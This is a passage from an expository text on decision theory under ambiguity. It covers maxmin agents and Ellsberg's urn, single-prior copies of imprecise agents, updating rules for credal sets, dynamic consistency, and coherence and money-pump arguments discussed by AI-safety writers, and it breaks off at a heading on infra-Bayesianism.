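If we drop the caution axiom and assume uncertainty aversion separately, the subjective ranking can be based on a smaller credal set inside the objective one. In the urn example, the agent might apply the maxmin rule only to values of b between 1/6 and 1/2.

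The theorem also suggests why an agent might accept independence for one ranking and reject it for the other. If it has sound reasons to prefer f to g, those reasons still apply when it mixes each with the same third act. But the agent may treat black and yellow as equally good only because it has no information favouring either. Gilboa and colleagues argue that such a default judgement is a poor basis for further conclusions, so the agent can reasonably prefer the mixture of black and yellow to black alone.

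An agent that wants its complete ranking to satisfy both full independence and consistency must select one distribution from the credal set and maximise expected utility under it. It then chooses as a Bayesian would, so it can no longer make the Ellsberg choices.

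## Copying an imprecise agent with a single prior

No Bayesian with ordinary beliefs and values makes both of Ellsberg's choices, but one with strange beliefs or values might. An ordinary Bayesian might also match a maxmin agent's choice from any single menu. When a Bayesian would make the same choices as an agent, we cannot tell from the choices alone that the agent's beliefs are imprecise.

### Paranoid Perry and Cautious Caul

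Nate Soares, who works on the theory of rational agents, wrote a series of blog posts about a friend who follows the maxmin rule. In the last post, *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares rejects the rule with an argument that relies on two imaginary Bayesians who make the same choices as the friend.

Paranoid Perry believes that nature is hostile and settles everything ambiguous after seeing which act Perry has chosen. On Ellsberg's urn, Perry is certain that there are no black balls if it bets on black, and no yellow balls if it bets on red or yellow. Perry maximises expected utility in the ordinary way, but it evaluates each act using the worst distribution in the credal set for that act, so the expected utility it calculates is the maxmin value. To match maxmin on statewise mixtures, Perry must also believe that nature sees its plan but not the coin. If Perry believed that nature saw the coin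 too, it would give mixtures the same values as under set mixing.

Cautious Caul believes that a world exists for every distribution in the credal set, with a copy of Caul in each. It cares only about the world where its chosen act has the worst odds. If it bets on black, it cares only about the copy whose urn has no black balls. Caul's utility for an act is therefore the act's lowest expected payoff across these worlds, and maximising it is the same as following the maxmin rule. An observer might mistake the payoff inside a world for Caul's utility.

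Neither agent fits Savage's theorem, which requires one probability function for all acts and utilities for outcomes that don't depend on the act chosen. Perry's probabilities change with the act, and so do Caul's utilities.

### Soares's case against the rule

Soares finds both agents mad, and rejects the maxmin rule for the same reasons. Suppose one of two tennis players would beat the other 99 times in 100, but Perry doesn't know which one. A bookmaker offers odds of 2 to 1 on whichever player Perry likes. A Bayesian who thinks each player equally likely to be the better one expects to gain 0.5 · 2 − 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 for each dollar staked. Perry expects 0.01 · 2 − 0.99 · 1 = −0.97 on either player and refuses, even if the match is already over and nature would have to change the past. Caul also refuses, but accepts odds of 100 to 1, where its expected gain in the worst world is a cent per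 dollar. If the agent thinks its probability for each player should be either 0 or 1, it refuses odds of a billion to one.

This objection is serious for a maxmin agent that must name a player, but weaker for one that can toss a coin to choose. The coin gives the agent an even chance of winning, whichever player is better, so it values the bet at 0.5 and accepts.

Soares's second example is a choice between two drawers in a box. The agent is ignorant about which of two boxes it faces.

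| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 1% chance of gaining $99,300, otherwise lose $1,000 (average gain $3) | gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 1% chance of gaining $99,500, otherwise lose $1,000 (average gain $5) | gain $10 |

Soares expects most people to choose drawer B. If utility is money, an agent following the maxmin rule chooses drawer A, because its lowest average payoff is $3, compared with $2 for drawer B. The agent then has a 99% chance of losing $1,000. Such an agent is cautious about one kind of uncertainty and gambles freely on the rest. Soares argues that the utilities should account for caution instead. A Bayesian may prefer a sure $100 to a gamble that loses $898 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise gains $101, although the gamble averages slightly more, because losing $898 hurts so much.

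The drawer example shows that the maxmin rule cannot replace risk aversion, but its defenders need not claim that it can. A maxmin agent also chooses drawer B if it dislikes losing $1,000 enough, and a Bayesian whose utility equals money also chooses drawer A if it is more than 5/6 sure of facing Box 1.

Perry's madness is also weaker evidence against the rule than Soares suggests. Perry has a false belief about nature that no evidence can shift. A maxmin agent can make the same choices without that belief, because it wants a guarantee. Soares allows that the rule may be a useful heuristic for people, who tend to be overconfident and to mistake money for utility.

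In the comments on *Knightian uncertainty*, one reader imagines that someone flips a coin, looks at it and keeps the result secret. Your probability for heads is 1/2, but you should not offer to take either side of a bet, since the other person would choose the winning side. So an ordinary Bayesian can refuse both sides out of suspicion. Another reader replies that suspicion can also be a reason to prefer the ambiguous bet. If a casino employee offers to exchange your bet on yellow for one on red, the employee may know that the urn is full of yellow balls. A maxmin agent that ignores this possibility prefers to exchange.

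According to a further comment, any rule that no Bayesian could follow does worse than some rule that a Bayesian could follow. But a Bayesian may also refuse whichever bet is offered if it thinks the bookmaker knows more than it does, so a single prior may be enough to copy that behaviour.

### Least favourable priors

Perry's beliefs change with its choice. On some menus, a Bayesian can match the maxmin agent with a single prior that stays fixed whatever it chooses. Write E(f, P) for the expected utility of act f under distribution P. On every menu,

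max over f of [min over P of E(f, P)] ≤ min over P of [max over f of E(f, P)].

The left side is the best guarantee the agent can obtain. The right side is the expected utility of a Bayesian whose prior is chosen from the credal set to make its best option as poor as possible. A prior that achieves this minimum is a least favourable prior.

The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two sides are equal. It is enough that there are finitely many states, that the credal set is convex and compact (which here means that it contains its boundary), and that the menu consists of finitely many acts and all their statewise mixtures. Let v be the common value, f\* the maxmin choice and P\* a least favourable prior. Then:

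- E(f\*, P\*) is at least v, because f\* guarantees v under every distribution in the credal set.
- E(f\*, P\*) is at most v, because no act on the menu has an expected utility above v under P\*.

So f\* has expected utility v under P\*, and nothing on the menu has a higher one. A Bayesian with the prior P\* could choose f\* too.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, treat the problem as a game in which the agent and nature move simultaneously, so nature, unlike Perry's opponent, does not respond to the agent's choice. They also show that a least favourable prior maximises a generalised entropy, which is the lowest expected loss the agent can achieve when it knows the distribution. For example, suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to the colours in Ellsberg's urn and loses the negative logarithm of the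 probability it gave to the colour drawn. Generalised entropy is then Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which is highest when each colour has probability 1/3. Forecasting 1/3 for each colour also minimises the worst expected loss.

The menu of black, yellow and a sure 0.3 shows why the mixtures matter.

| Menu | Best guarantee | Best expected utility under the least favourable prior (b = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
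| black, yellow, sure 0.3 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| the same with all mixtures | 1/3 | 1/3 |

On the first menu, the maxmin agent takes the sure 0.3, which is not the best option under any prior. When the mixtures are added, it instead takes the half-and-half mixture of black and yellow, which a Bayesian with b = 1/3 could also take. The coin used for mixing needn't be perfectly fair, because a coin that selects black with probability x guarantees 2/3 times the smaller of x and 1 − x, which exceeds 0.3 whenever x is between 0.45 and 0.55.

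The copy is still imperfect, because the maxmin agent strictly prefers the mixture to either bet, while the Bayesian with b = 1/3 values all three at 1/3. The maxmin agent would give up as much as 0.03 to keep the mixture on the menu with the sure 0.3, but the Bayesian would give up nothing. A least favourable prior makes the maxmin choice permissible, but it may make other choices permissible too.

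*Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that in infinite problems the minimax theorem can fail and a least favourable prior need not exist. It proves that if the minimax value is finite, the minimax procedure is still Bayesian in an extended sense that allows infinitesimal probabilities.

### Wald's theorem and Kuzmics's use of it

In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), the statistician Abraham Wald proved a broader result about procedures for drawing conclusions from data. Each procedure has an expected loss for every possible value of the unknown quantity. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, for any procedure there is a Bayesian one whose expected loss is no higher at any of these values. Statisticians call this a complete class theorem because someone who considers only Bayesian procedures never misses a better one.

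*Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) applies the theorem to ambiguity. An agent who follows Wald's approach may rank acts in a way no Bayesian would, but always chooses as if maximising expected utility. As Kuzmics and colleagues make explicit, the result requires that the agent can randomise over its options and commit to the outcome of the randomisation.

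A lemma about games that David Pearce published in 1984 explains why. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) translate it into decision theory in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*. With finitely many states, if an option is not best under any prior, some randomised choice is strictly better in every state. In the urn example, the states are the possible compositions of the urn, not the colours drawn, and the coin toss between black and yellow is better than the sure 0.3 whatever the composition. So if the menu includes these randomised choices, any agent that never takes an option when another is better in every state must choose something that a Bayesian could choose. This result applies to the Choquet, variational and smooth models and Bewley's rule, as well as maxmin.

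Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that the copy doesn't need a prior more extreme than anything the agent believes, provided the agent prefers one option to another whenever every distribution in its credal set favours the first. If the credal set is also closed and convex, the prior can come from the set itself.

The result need not hold for an agent that doesn't treat a coin toss as a hedge. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* uses an axiom of *ex ante* neutrality to randomisation, which leads to a rule that averages the maxmin values of the separate acts. An agent with the full credal set that follows this rule keeps the sure 0.3 even when it could toss a coin between black and yellow.

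### Hedges that need no coin

Ordinary menus sometimes allow enough hedging for an agent with a single prior to copy an imprecise one. Greinecker and Kuzmics's main example is an asset that will be worth either −1 or 1. A trader can buy or sell up to one unit. The trader's credal set puts the probability that the asset will be worth 1 anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4, so the asset's expected value lies between −0.5 and 0.5. At any known price inside that range, a risk-neutral maxmin trader does nothing. A risk-neutral Bayesian would buy or sell unless the price equalled its expected value for the asset.

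Now suppose that the trader must place its orders before it learns the price. For simplicity, let all prices between −1 and 1 be equally likely and carry no information about the asset. One order buys below −0.5, sells above 0.5 and does nothing in between. Another buys below 0 and sells above 0. The second order makes extra purchases a quarter of the time, at an average price of −0.25, and extra sales a quarter of the time, at an average price of 0.25. If x is the asset's final value, its extra expected profit is

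1/4 · (x + 0.25) + 1/4 · (0.25 − x) = 0.125.

Since x cancels, the second order is better whatever the asset is worth, so the maxmin trader abandons the first. The random price serves the same purpose as a coin toss. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a more general version, in which prices can be informative and the trader can be uncertain about how they relate to the asset's value. It holds if no single price has positive probability or if the trader doesn't seek risk.

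Evidence about an urn can provide a hedge in the same way. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022) returns to the bets on white, green and yellow, in which white has a known 0.49 chance of winning. The agent now plans which colour to bet on after each possible result of two preliminary draws, with replacement, from the green and yellow urn. Green then yellow is as likely as yellow then green, whatever the urn contains. If the agent bets on green after the first sequence and yellow after the second, it wins half the time in these cases, which is better than betting on white after both.

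However, these hedges don't guarantee that an agent with a single prior can copy the imprecise agent's choices from every menu. One possible plan is to bet on white after two yellow draws and on green otherwise. No other single plan does better in every state, but no Bayesian would choose this plan, because after any draws either green or yellow has a probability of at least 1/2.

### Why no prior serves both of Ellsberg's choices

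The theorems above give a prior for each menu separately. Red beats black only if b, the probability of black, is below 1/3, and black-or-yellow beats red-or-yellow only if b is above 1/3. Each of Ellsberg's choices therefore maximises expected utility under some prior, but no single prior works for both.

If we see only the agent's choices and not its strict preferences, a Bayesian with b = 1/3 could choose as Ellsberg's bettors do, because it is indifferent in both cases. We can rule this out by reducing the prize for the bets with known chances from 1 to 0.9, so that red is worth 0.3 and black-or-yellow 0.6. The maxmin agent with the full credal set still chooses both, because black guarantees an expected payoff of only 0 and red-or-yellow only 1/3. A Bayesian chooses red only if b is at most 0.3, and black-or-yellow only if b is at least 0.4, so no single prior gives both choices. Adding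 mixtures to each menu changes neither the maxmin agent's choices nor these limits on b.

The outcome is different if the agent makes both choices together and receives the total payoff from a single draw. There are then four plans, with the reduced prizes in the first, third and fourth:

| Plan | Expected total | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| red, and black-or-yellow | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| black, and red-or-yellow | 1 | 1 |
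| red, and red-or-yellow | 1.3 − b | 0.633 |
| black, and black-or-yellow | b + 0.6 | 0.6 |

The maxmin agent now takes black and red-or-yellow, the reverse of Ellsberg's pattern, because the two ambiguous bets hedge each other perfectly. This plan also maximises expected utility under any prior with b between 0.3 and 0.4. So whether a Bayesian can copy the agent depends on whether we treat the bets as two decisions or one. The same problem affects experiments, since a subject who answers several questions may give apparently inconsistent answers as a hedge. Kuzmics and colleagues avoid it by asking each subject for a single choice with real money at stake.

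### Writing the ambiguity into the outcomes

A Bayesian can still hold that Ellsberg's bettors maximise expected utility and that we have described their outcomes wrongly. Suppose that winning and losing are each worse by the same amount d when the odds are unknown. If the probability of black is b = 1/3, the bets on black and on red-or-yellow are worth 1/3 − d and 2/3 − d, while red and black-or-yellow are still worth 1/3 and 2/3. A single prior then gives both of Ellsberg's choices for any positive d.

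Soares defends this kind of move with an example. Each of two potions makes you sick on its own, but drinking both gives you superpowers. You can sensibly refuse either one alone and accept the pair, because the final result is what matters. Soares concludes that if an agent's preferences seem to call for anything but maximising expected utility, "then you've misplaced your 'utility' label".

The potions are a good case for redescription because we can check their effects without looking at anyone's choices. The same would be true of Ellsberg's bettors if losing at unknown odds caused them measurable distress. Without such a check, we could include the act itself in the description of its outcome, then assign utility 1 to whatever the agent chose and 0 to everything else. Every possible choice would then maximise expected utility, so the theory would have no content.

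Redescription also makes Savage's theorem harder to apply. The theorem requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including those that give the same outcome in every state. But no option can give the redescribed outcome "losing a bet with unknown odds" in every state, because a bet that loses in every state has known odds.

Theorists can redescribe the states instead. *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory* notes that nobody can observe which states an agent has in mind. It recommends looking for a different set of states, with a probability function, whenever choices conflict with expected utility on the first set. This works for Perry if each state specifies how nature would fill the urn in response to every possible bet, and Perry is certain that nature would respond to each bet in the way that is worst for Perry. One prior then covers all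 its choices, but only because the states already contain the rule that the prior was supposed to explain.

Redescription keeps some testable content if we fix in advance which features of an option may affect its outcomes, and how. Suppose the penalty d must be proportional to half the width of the range of winning chances, at the same rate for every bet. This is the alpha-maxmin rule again, and the redescribed outcomes are belief states. We can work out the rate from one bet, and an agent whose penalty grows with the cube of the width would be a counterexample to the description.

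## Checking the representation in choices made over time

A rule that represents an agent's one-off choices may give conflicting advice when choices come in sequence. Suppose a biased coin lands heads with some probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent knows nothing more about it. A bet on either side costs 0.50 and pays 1.10 if it wins. The expected gain from betting on heads is 1.10p − 0.50, which is lowest at p = 0.4:

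0.4 · 1.10 − 0.50 = −0.06.

The lowest expected gain from betting on tails is also −0.06, at p = 0.6, so a maxmin agent refuses either bet.

Now suppose that a fair coin will determine which bet the agent gets, and that it must accept or refuse before the toss. Its expected gain from accepting is

½ · (1.10p − 0.50) + ½ · (1.10(1 − p) − 0.50) = 0.05,

whatever p is, so it accepts. But if it sees the fair coin first, it faces a single bet, refuses it and gains nothing. The agent therefore prefers not to see the fair coin before deciding, and would pay almost 0.05 to avoid seeing it. A Bayesian would never pay to avoid this information, because it could look at the coin and still do what it had planned.

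### Aversion to free information

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses examples like this to argue that Ellsberg's choices are irrational. In a version with the urn of 90 balls, the agent wins if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent learns this and then bets on red or black. Before the draw, planning to bet on black amounts to betting on black-or-yellow, which is worth 2/3 to a maxmin agent, while planning to bet on red amounts to betting on red-or-yellow, which is worth 1/3. So the agent plans to bet on black.

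Suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its credal set. The probability of black becomes b/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 0 to 2/3, and that of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. Red is now worth 1/3 and black 0, so the agent switches to red.

A naive agent doesn't foresee the switch. Given a choice between taking red-or-yellow outright and paying 0.01 to choose later, it pays, expecting to end up with black-or-yellow. It then switches and gets red-or-yellow minus 0.01, which is worse in every state than the option it turned down. A sophisticated agent predicts its own switch and takes red-or-yellow outright. But if it can also choose between the two bets without learning whether the ball is yellow, it prefers not to learn, because it can then carry out its plan of taking black-or-yellow, which it values at 2/3 rather than the 1/3 it assigns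 to red-or-yellow.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the agent is trading the value of information against the value of commitment. A modified example separates the two. The agent chooses between a bet on red-or-yellow and a bet on black, either at once or after learning whether the ball is yellow. If it chooses at once, it can secure 1/3. If it could commit to a plan, it would take red-or-yellow if the ball is yellow and black otherwise. That plan is worth 2/3, so the information is worth 1/3 to an agent that can commit. Without commitment, the agent abandons the plan and takes red-or-yellow whatever it learns. It then secures only 1/3, so the information neither helps nor harms it.

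This shows that the agent doesn't dislike information as such. But it needs commitment only because it would later choose differently by following the same rule, and theorists disagree about whether that is a defect. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare the agent with a smoker who throws away cigarettes. They argue that the smoker can't reason away a craving, whereas the agent can revise how it models its uncertainty. Siniscalchi thinks theorists should let the agent reconsider its preferences and then accept whatever preferences remain, even if they conflict over time.

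### Counting the branches that did not happen

An agent with both dynamic consistency and consequentialism would avoid such conflicts. Dynamic consistency means that the agent is still willing to carry out its original plan when it reaches each later choice. Consequentialism, in decision theory, means that each choice depends only on what can still happen. The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent with both properties must satisfy independence. Siniscalchi concludes that a theory can combine any two of dynamic consistency, consequentialism and unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three.

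Machina defends giving up consequentialism, which he described in 1989 as "snipping" the decision tree just before the current choice and throwing the rest away. For an agent that violates independence, the value of one branch depends on what the other branches contain, so discarding them changes the problem. In the coin example, the bet on heads was part of a balanced pair, and an agent that remembers this can still accept the bet after seeing the coin.

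Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent takes sunk costs into account. Suppose it can pay 0.3 before the draw to win on yellow as well as on the colour it later chooses. Paying and then betting on black is worth 2/3 − 0.3, or about 0.367, while not paying and betting on red is worth 1/3, so the agent pays. At a price of 0.35, it doesn't pay. Once yellow is ruled out, it bets on black if it has paid and on red if it has not, although it has the same information and options in both cases.

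Defenders of Machina's view can reply that the lost money doesn't explain the difference. The agent that paid would have won on yellow, which made black the better hedge. Al-Najjar and Weinstein ask why a hedge should matter once the agent learns that it can no longer pay off. Siniscalchi finds their sunk-cost example unconvincing but shares some of their doubts about dropping consequentialism.

Edward McClennen developed the same approach into a theory of resolute choice, in which the agent chooses the best plan for the whole tree and then carries it out. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* uses this theory to argue that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation. A resolute maxmin agent accepts whichever bet the fair coin selects, so it loses nothing by seeing the coin. It is still averse to ambiguity, since it refuses the bet on heads if it knows from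 the start that only that bet will be available, which leaves it without a hedge.

In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley cites a dilemma that Johan Gustafsson raised for resolute choice. When it is time to carry out the plan, the agent either acts against its current preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed them, which does not defend the original ones. The author replies that the agent may have had preferences about whole courses of events all along. This reply is coherent, but it means that we can't predict what the agent will do when offered a bet from the bet's maxmin value alone, without knowing what plan the bet belongs to.

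### Rules for updating a credal set

If the agent does not simply stick to a plan, its later choices depend on how it updates its credal set. Kovach (2023), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, compares the main rules:

- Full Bayesian updating applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set.
- Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event the highest probability, and updates those.
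- Partial Bayesian updating, Kovach's own proposal, keeps each distribution that gave the event at least some fraction of that highest probability.
- Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff's approach discards distributions as necessary to make the agent's original plan optimal.

Kovach illustrates the first three rules with a saver who consults three economic forecasters and then learns that the economy is not growing. The forecasters had given this event probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. Under full Bayesian updating, the saver takes the first forecaster as seriously as the others. Under maximum likelihood updating, she keeps only the third, even though the second's forecast was nearly as good. With a threshold of 0.9, she drops only the first.

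In the urn example, the probability that the ball is not yellow is 1/3 + b, which is highest when there are no yellow balls. After the maxmin agent learns that the ball is not yellow, its values are as follows.

| Updating rule | Values of b kept | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| full Bayesian | 0 to 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| partial Bayesian, threshold 0.6 | 0.267 to 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.444 |
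| maximum likelihood | 2/3 only | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Hanany–Klibanoff, after planning red | 0 to 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Hanany–Klibanoff, after planning black | 1/6 to 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Under the first three rules, the agent's new beliefs depend only on what it has learned, so none of these rules can preserve both the plan to bet on red when yellow loses and the plan to bet on black when yellow wins. Full Bayesian updating overturns the second plan, and the other two rules overturn the first. Hanany and Klibanoff's approach preserves both, though in the last row the agent is only indifferent between the bets. Its drawback is that two agents with the same initial beliefs and the same evidence can end up with different beliefs because they had different plans.

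Kovach proves that the more distributions an agent discards, the less ambiguity averse it is afterwards. Discarding distributions can also make the order of evidence matter, because an early observation may eliminate a distribution that later observations would have supported. Only full Bayesian updating always avoids this dependence on order. Cheng's relative maximum likelihood rule shrinks the whole set towards the most likely distributions before updating. On the urn, where only b varies, this rule gives the same result as partial Bayesian updating with a suitable threshold, but the two rules generally differ on larger sets.

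### Rectangular credal sets

Dynamic consistency and consequentialism are compatible with the maxmin rule if the credal set has the right shape for the information the agent will receive. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, derive this shape, which they call rectangular, from axioms that include dynamic consistency. Take any two distributions P and Q in the set, and an event E that the agent may learn. The set must also contain the distribution R that takes the probability of E from P and the probabilities within E from Q:

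R(s) = P(E) · Q(s given E), for each state s in E,

and likewise for the other events the agent may learn instead. The worst case for a whole plan then combines the worst cases at each stage, so a plan that is best in advance stays best. The agent uses full Bayesian updating, but Kovach notes that with a rectangular set the partial and maximum likelihood rules are equivalent to it.

The credal set for Ellsberg's urn is rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is red, but not if the agent will learn whether it is yellow. Let P be the distribution for an urn with no black balls, so that "not yellow" has probability 1/3, and let Q be the distribution for an urn with no yellow balls, so that red has probability 1/3 given "not yellow". Combining P's probability of "not yellow" with Q's probability of red given "not yellow" gives red a probability of 1/9, although the agent knows that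 it is 1/3.

In the smallest rectangular set that contains all the original distributions, the probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" vary independently, each from 1/3 to 1. The maxmin values change as follows.

| Bet on | Original set | Rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| black | 0 | 0 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

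The agent now prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, so it no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice. It has become consistent by ignoring its knowledge that a third of the balls are red. The alternative is to keep the original set and exclude the kind of information that causes the inconsistency from the theory. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that learning a ball isn't yellow is ordinary, and a theory of rational choice should cover it.

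In the biased-coin example, a rectangular set lets p be 0.4 after the fair coin lands heads and 0.6 after tails. The plan to accept whichever bet the fair coin selects is then worth −0.06, and the agent refuses it both before and after the toss. Set mixing gives the same value because it also lets the unknowns in different branches vary separately. Both are reasonable only if someone can change the biased coin after seeing the fair one.

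A related restriction applies to other rules for ambiguity. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, study agents that choose consumption over time and value each plan recursively, from today's consumption and the value of what follows. Given a standard monotonicity condition, such an agent must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that its attitude to ambiguity does not change when it becomes better off by the same amount in every state. If it is also uncertainty averse, its preferences must be variational. These conditions exclude an agent that follows the smooth model and becomes less averse to ambiguity as it becomes better off.

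### Seidenfeld's argument for giving up ordering instead

Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, compares the two ways of accommodating Ellsberg's choices. He argues that giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequential choices, and that Isaac Levi's theory, which gives up ordering (a complete ranking) instead, avoids it.

The biased coin illustrates the argument. The maxmin agent values either bet at −0.06, so it is indifferent between the bet and a sure loss of 0.06. Suppose it must choose between them after the fair coin lands. Because it is indifferent, it may carry out either the plan "always bet" or the plan "always take the loss". Yet before the toss it strictly prefers "always bet", which is worth 0.05, to "always take the loss", which is worth −0.06. Replacing an option at a later choice with one the agent values equally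 has therefore changed the value of the whole plan.

This can't happen under Levi's theory if the agent has a set of probabilities and one utility function. Two options are then equally good only if they have the same expected utility under every distribution, so exchanging them never changes the value of a plan. The bet and the sure loss are not equally good, because the expected gain from the bet could be anything from −0.06 to 0.16.

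Hammond and McClennen replied in the same journal issue. According to its *Editors' Note*, McClennen preferred to give up independence rather than ordering, while Hammond opposed any weakening of expected utility theory. Hammond's reply, *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988), is one of a series of papers in which he used consequentialism to defend the theory's axioms as a whole. On McClennen's approach, a resolute agent that has planned to bet is not free to take the sure loss, even if it would be indifferent between the bet and the loss in isolation.

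Much of the later debate concerns the assumption that an agent may exchange equally good options at a later choice. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, says that a critic of independence can naturally complain that this assumption begs the question. Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of the assumption, which Rabinowicz argued was invalid. Seidenfeld responded that the proof applied only to agents whose preferences are stable over time, but Rabinowicz did not accept that this saved it. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, criticises Hammond's argument but finds Seidenfeld's much more persuasive than others had. She says its central issue is how we model future choices between branches the agent finds equally good.

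Letting the agent break ties in favour of its earlier plan does not help if the sure loss is reduced from 0.06 to 0.05, because there is then no tie. A maxmin agent that considers only what can still happen takes the loss after heads and after tails, although betting in both cases has a higher expected value for every p. Levi's theory also permits this mistake, because the sure loss is E-admissible after heads, where it is the better option if p is 0.4, and after tails, where it is the better option if p is 0.6. But the theory also permits betting in both cases, so the agent can carry out the better plan without acting against its preferences, which the maxmin agent cannot do. This seems to be the real advantage of giving up ordering.

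### Must a capable agent satisfy independence or completeness?

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley argues that there are no such theorems. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's is about dominated strategies. Wald's complete class theorem is, but Thornley points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

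Money-pump arguments are meant to show that violating an axiom leads to dominated strategies, but they need further assumptions. An agent that follows Bewley's rule doesn't rank a bet on yellow against a bet on black, whether or not the bet on black comes with a bonus of 0.01. If it holds the bet on black with the bonus, it might exchange this for the bet on yellow, and then exchange that for the bet on black without the bonus. It would then hold the same bet it started with, but would have lost the 0.01.

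The agent's preferences don't force it to make both exchanges. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. If the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can predict its own choices, this policy protects it from money pumps for completeness without ever requiring it to act against its preferences. Bewley's inertia also protects the agent, by stopping the first exchange.

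The policy is harder to apply when a chance event occurs between choices. Suppose the agent turns down an offer to commit to both biased-coin bets, and the fair coin then lands heads. The policy rules out a sure loss of 0.05 if the agent uses its preferences from before the toss, because it ranked that loss below the commitment it turned down. But the policy allows the loss if the agent uses its preferences from after the toss, because the commitment would have left it with a bet on heads, which it doesn't rank against the loss. The agent is protected from the loss only if it keeps using the earlier comparison. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore has to let the past affect its choices, much as a resolute agent does.

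A maxmin agent cannot use Thornley's defence, because its ranking is complete. Gustafsson argues against such agents in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*. He defends a weak form of independence, under which changing the part that two prospects share never reverses a strict preference between them. Ellsberg's choices violate even this form, so Gustafsson concludes that they are irrational.

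These arguments don't show that every capable agent must satisfy independence or completeness. An agent that can foresee its choices and keep to a plan can violate either axiom without pursuing a dominated strategy, as long as it gives up consequentialism. The dispute is about whether giving up consequentialism is rational. An agent that keeps consequentialism but violates independence must either avoid free information or accept plans that it considers worse.

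### Garrabrant's case against independence

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, thinks giving up consequentialism is right. In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, he calls expected utility maximisation "a mistake". As far as he knows, every argument for it assumes that an agent stops caring about the possible worlds that its observations rule out. An updateless agent, which chooses a policy for all possible observations and follows it, still cares about those worlds.

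Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, treated as one agent. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which would suit him very well and would suit Alice no better than Boston. They decide that if he doesn't get the job, they will move to Atlanta. Garrabrant's theory ranks options by a geometric average of the two people's expected utilities. If both people have equal weight, this gives the same ranking as multiplying their expected utilities. The following utilities illustrate the reversal.

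| Option | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| California (80%), otherwise Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.3 | 0.252 |
| California (80%), otherwise Boston | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.225 |

Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses the couple's ranking of them, which violates independence. If the job falls through, the couple still take into account how well Bob would have done in California, so they refuse a trader's offer to switch them to Boston for a penny.

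One critic on the forum argues that the outcomes should record whether Bob got the job, so that a single utility function can value Atlanta differently in the two cases. This restores independence, but it has the same drawback as redescribing the outcomes of Ellsberg's bets. Another critic suggests that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, leaving both better off. Garrabrant replies that he is assuming efficient compensation is impossible. The same critic objects that the couple have a decision procedure rather than preferences, and cites John Harsanyi's result that only a utilitarian rule gives a group von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences.

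*On The Independence Axiom* adds an argument from ergodicity economics, which evaluates gambles by the long-run growth of wealth. If an agent stakes a fraction f of its wealth at even odds and wins with probability p, its growth rate is

p · log(1 + f) + (1 − p) · log(1 − f).

For a fixed stake, expected growth is linear in p, so only the average value of p matters. The essay mistakenly describes it as concave in p and infers that not knowing p lowers average growth, which would justify Ellsberg's choices. The essay is right that an agent can't choose the best stake without knowing p, but the best stake for the average p gives the same expected growth as it would if p were known to have that value. If the agent could bet repeatedly on the same urn, it could even learn the composition and do better than with known odds.

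Garrabrant's example is more convincing, though it supports fairness better than it supports aversion to ambiguity. Alice can reasonably point out that Bob had a good chance, even after he has lost it. In the coin example, the bet on tails mattered only as insurance against an unfavourable p, and that insurance can't pay out once the fair coin has landed heads.

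## Applying the tests to an infra-Bayesian agent

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and choice that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent gives prior weights to many hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, but each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, to which the agent applies the maxmin rule. The theory involves both set mixtures and statewise mixtures. Kosoy has also proposed testing a decision rule by whether an agent that follows it can learn, a test that the older axiomatic theories did not use.

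### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

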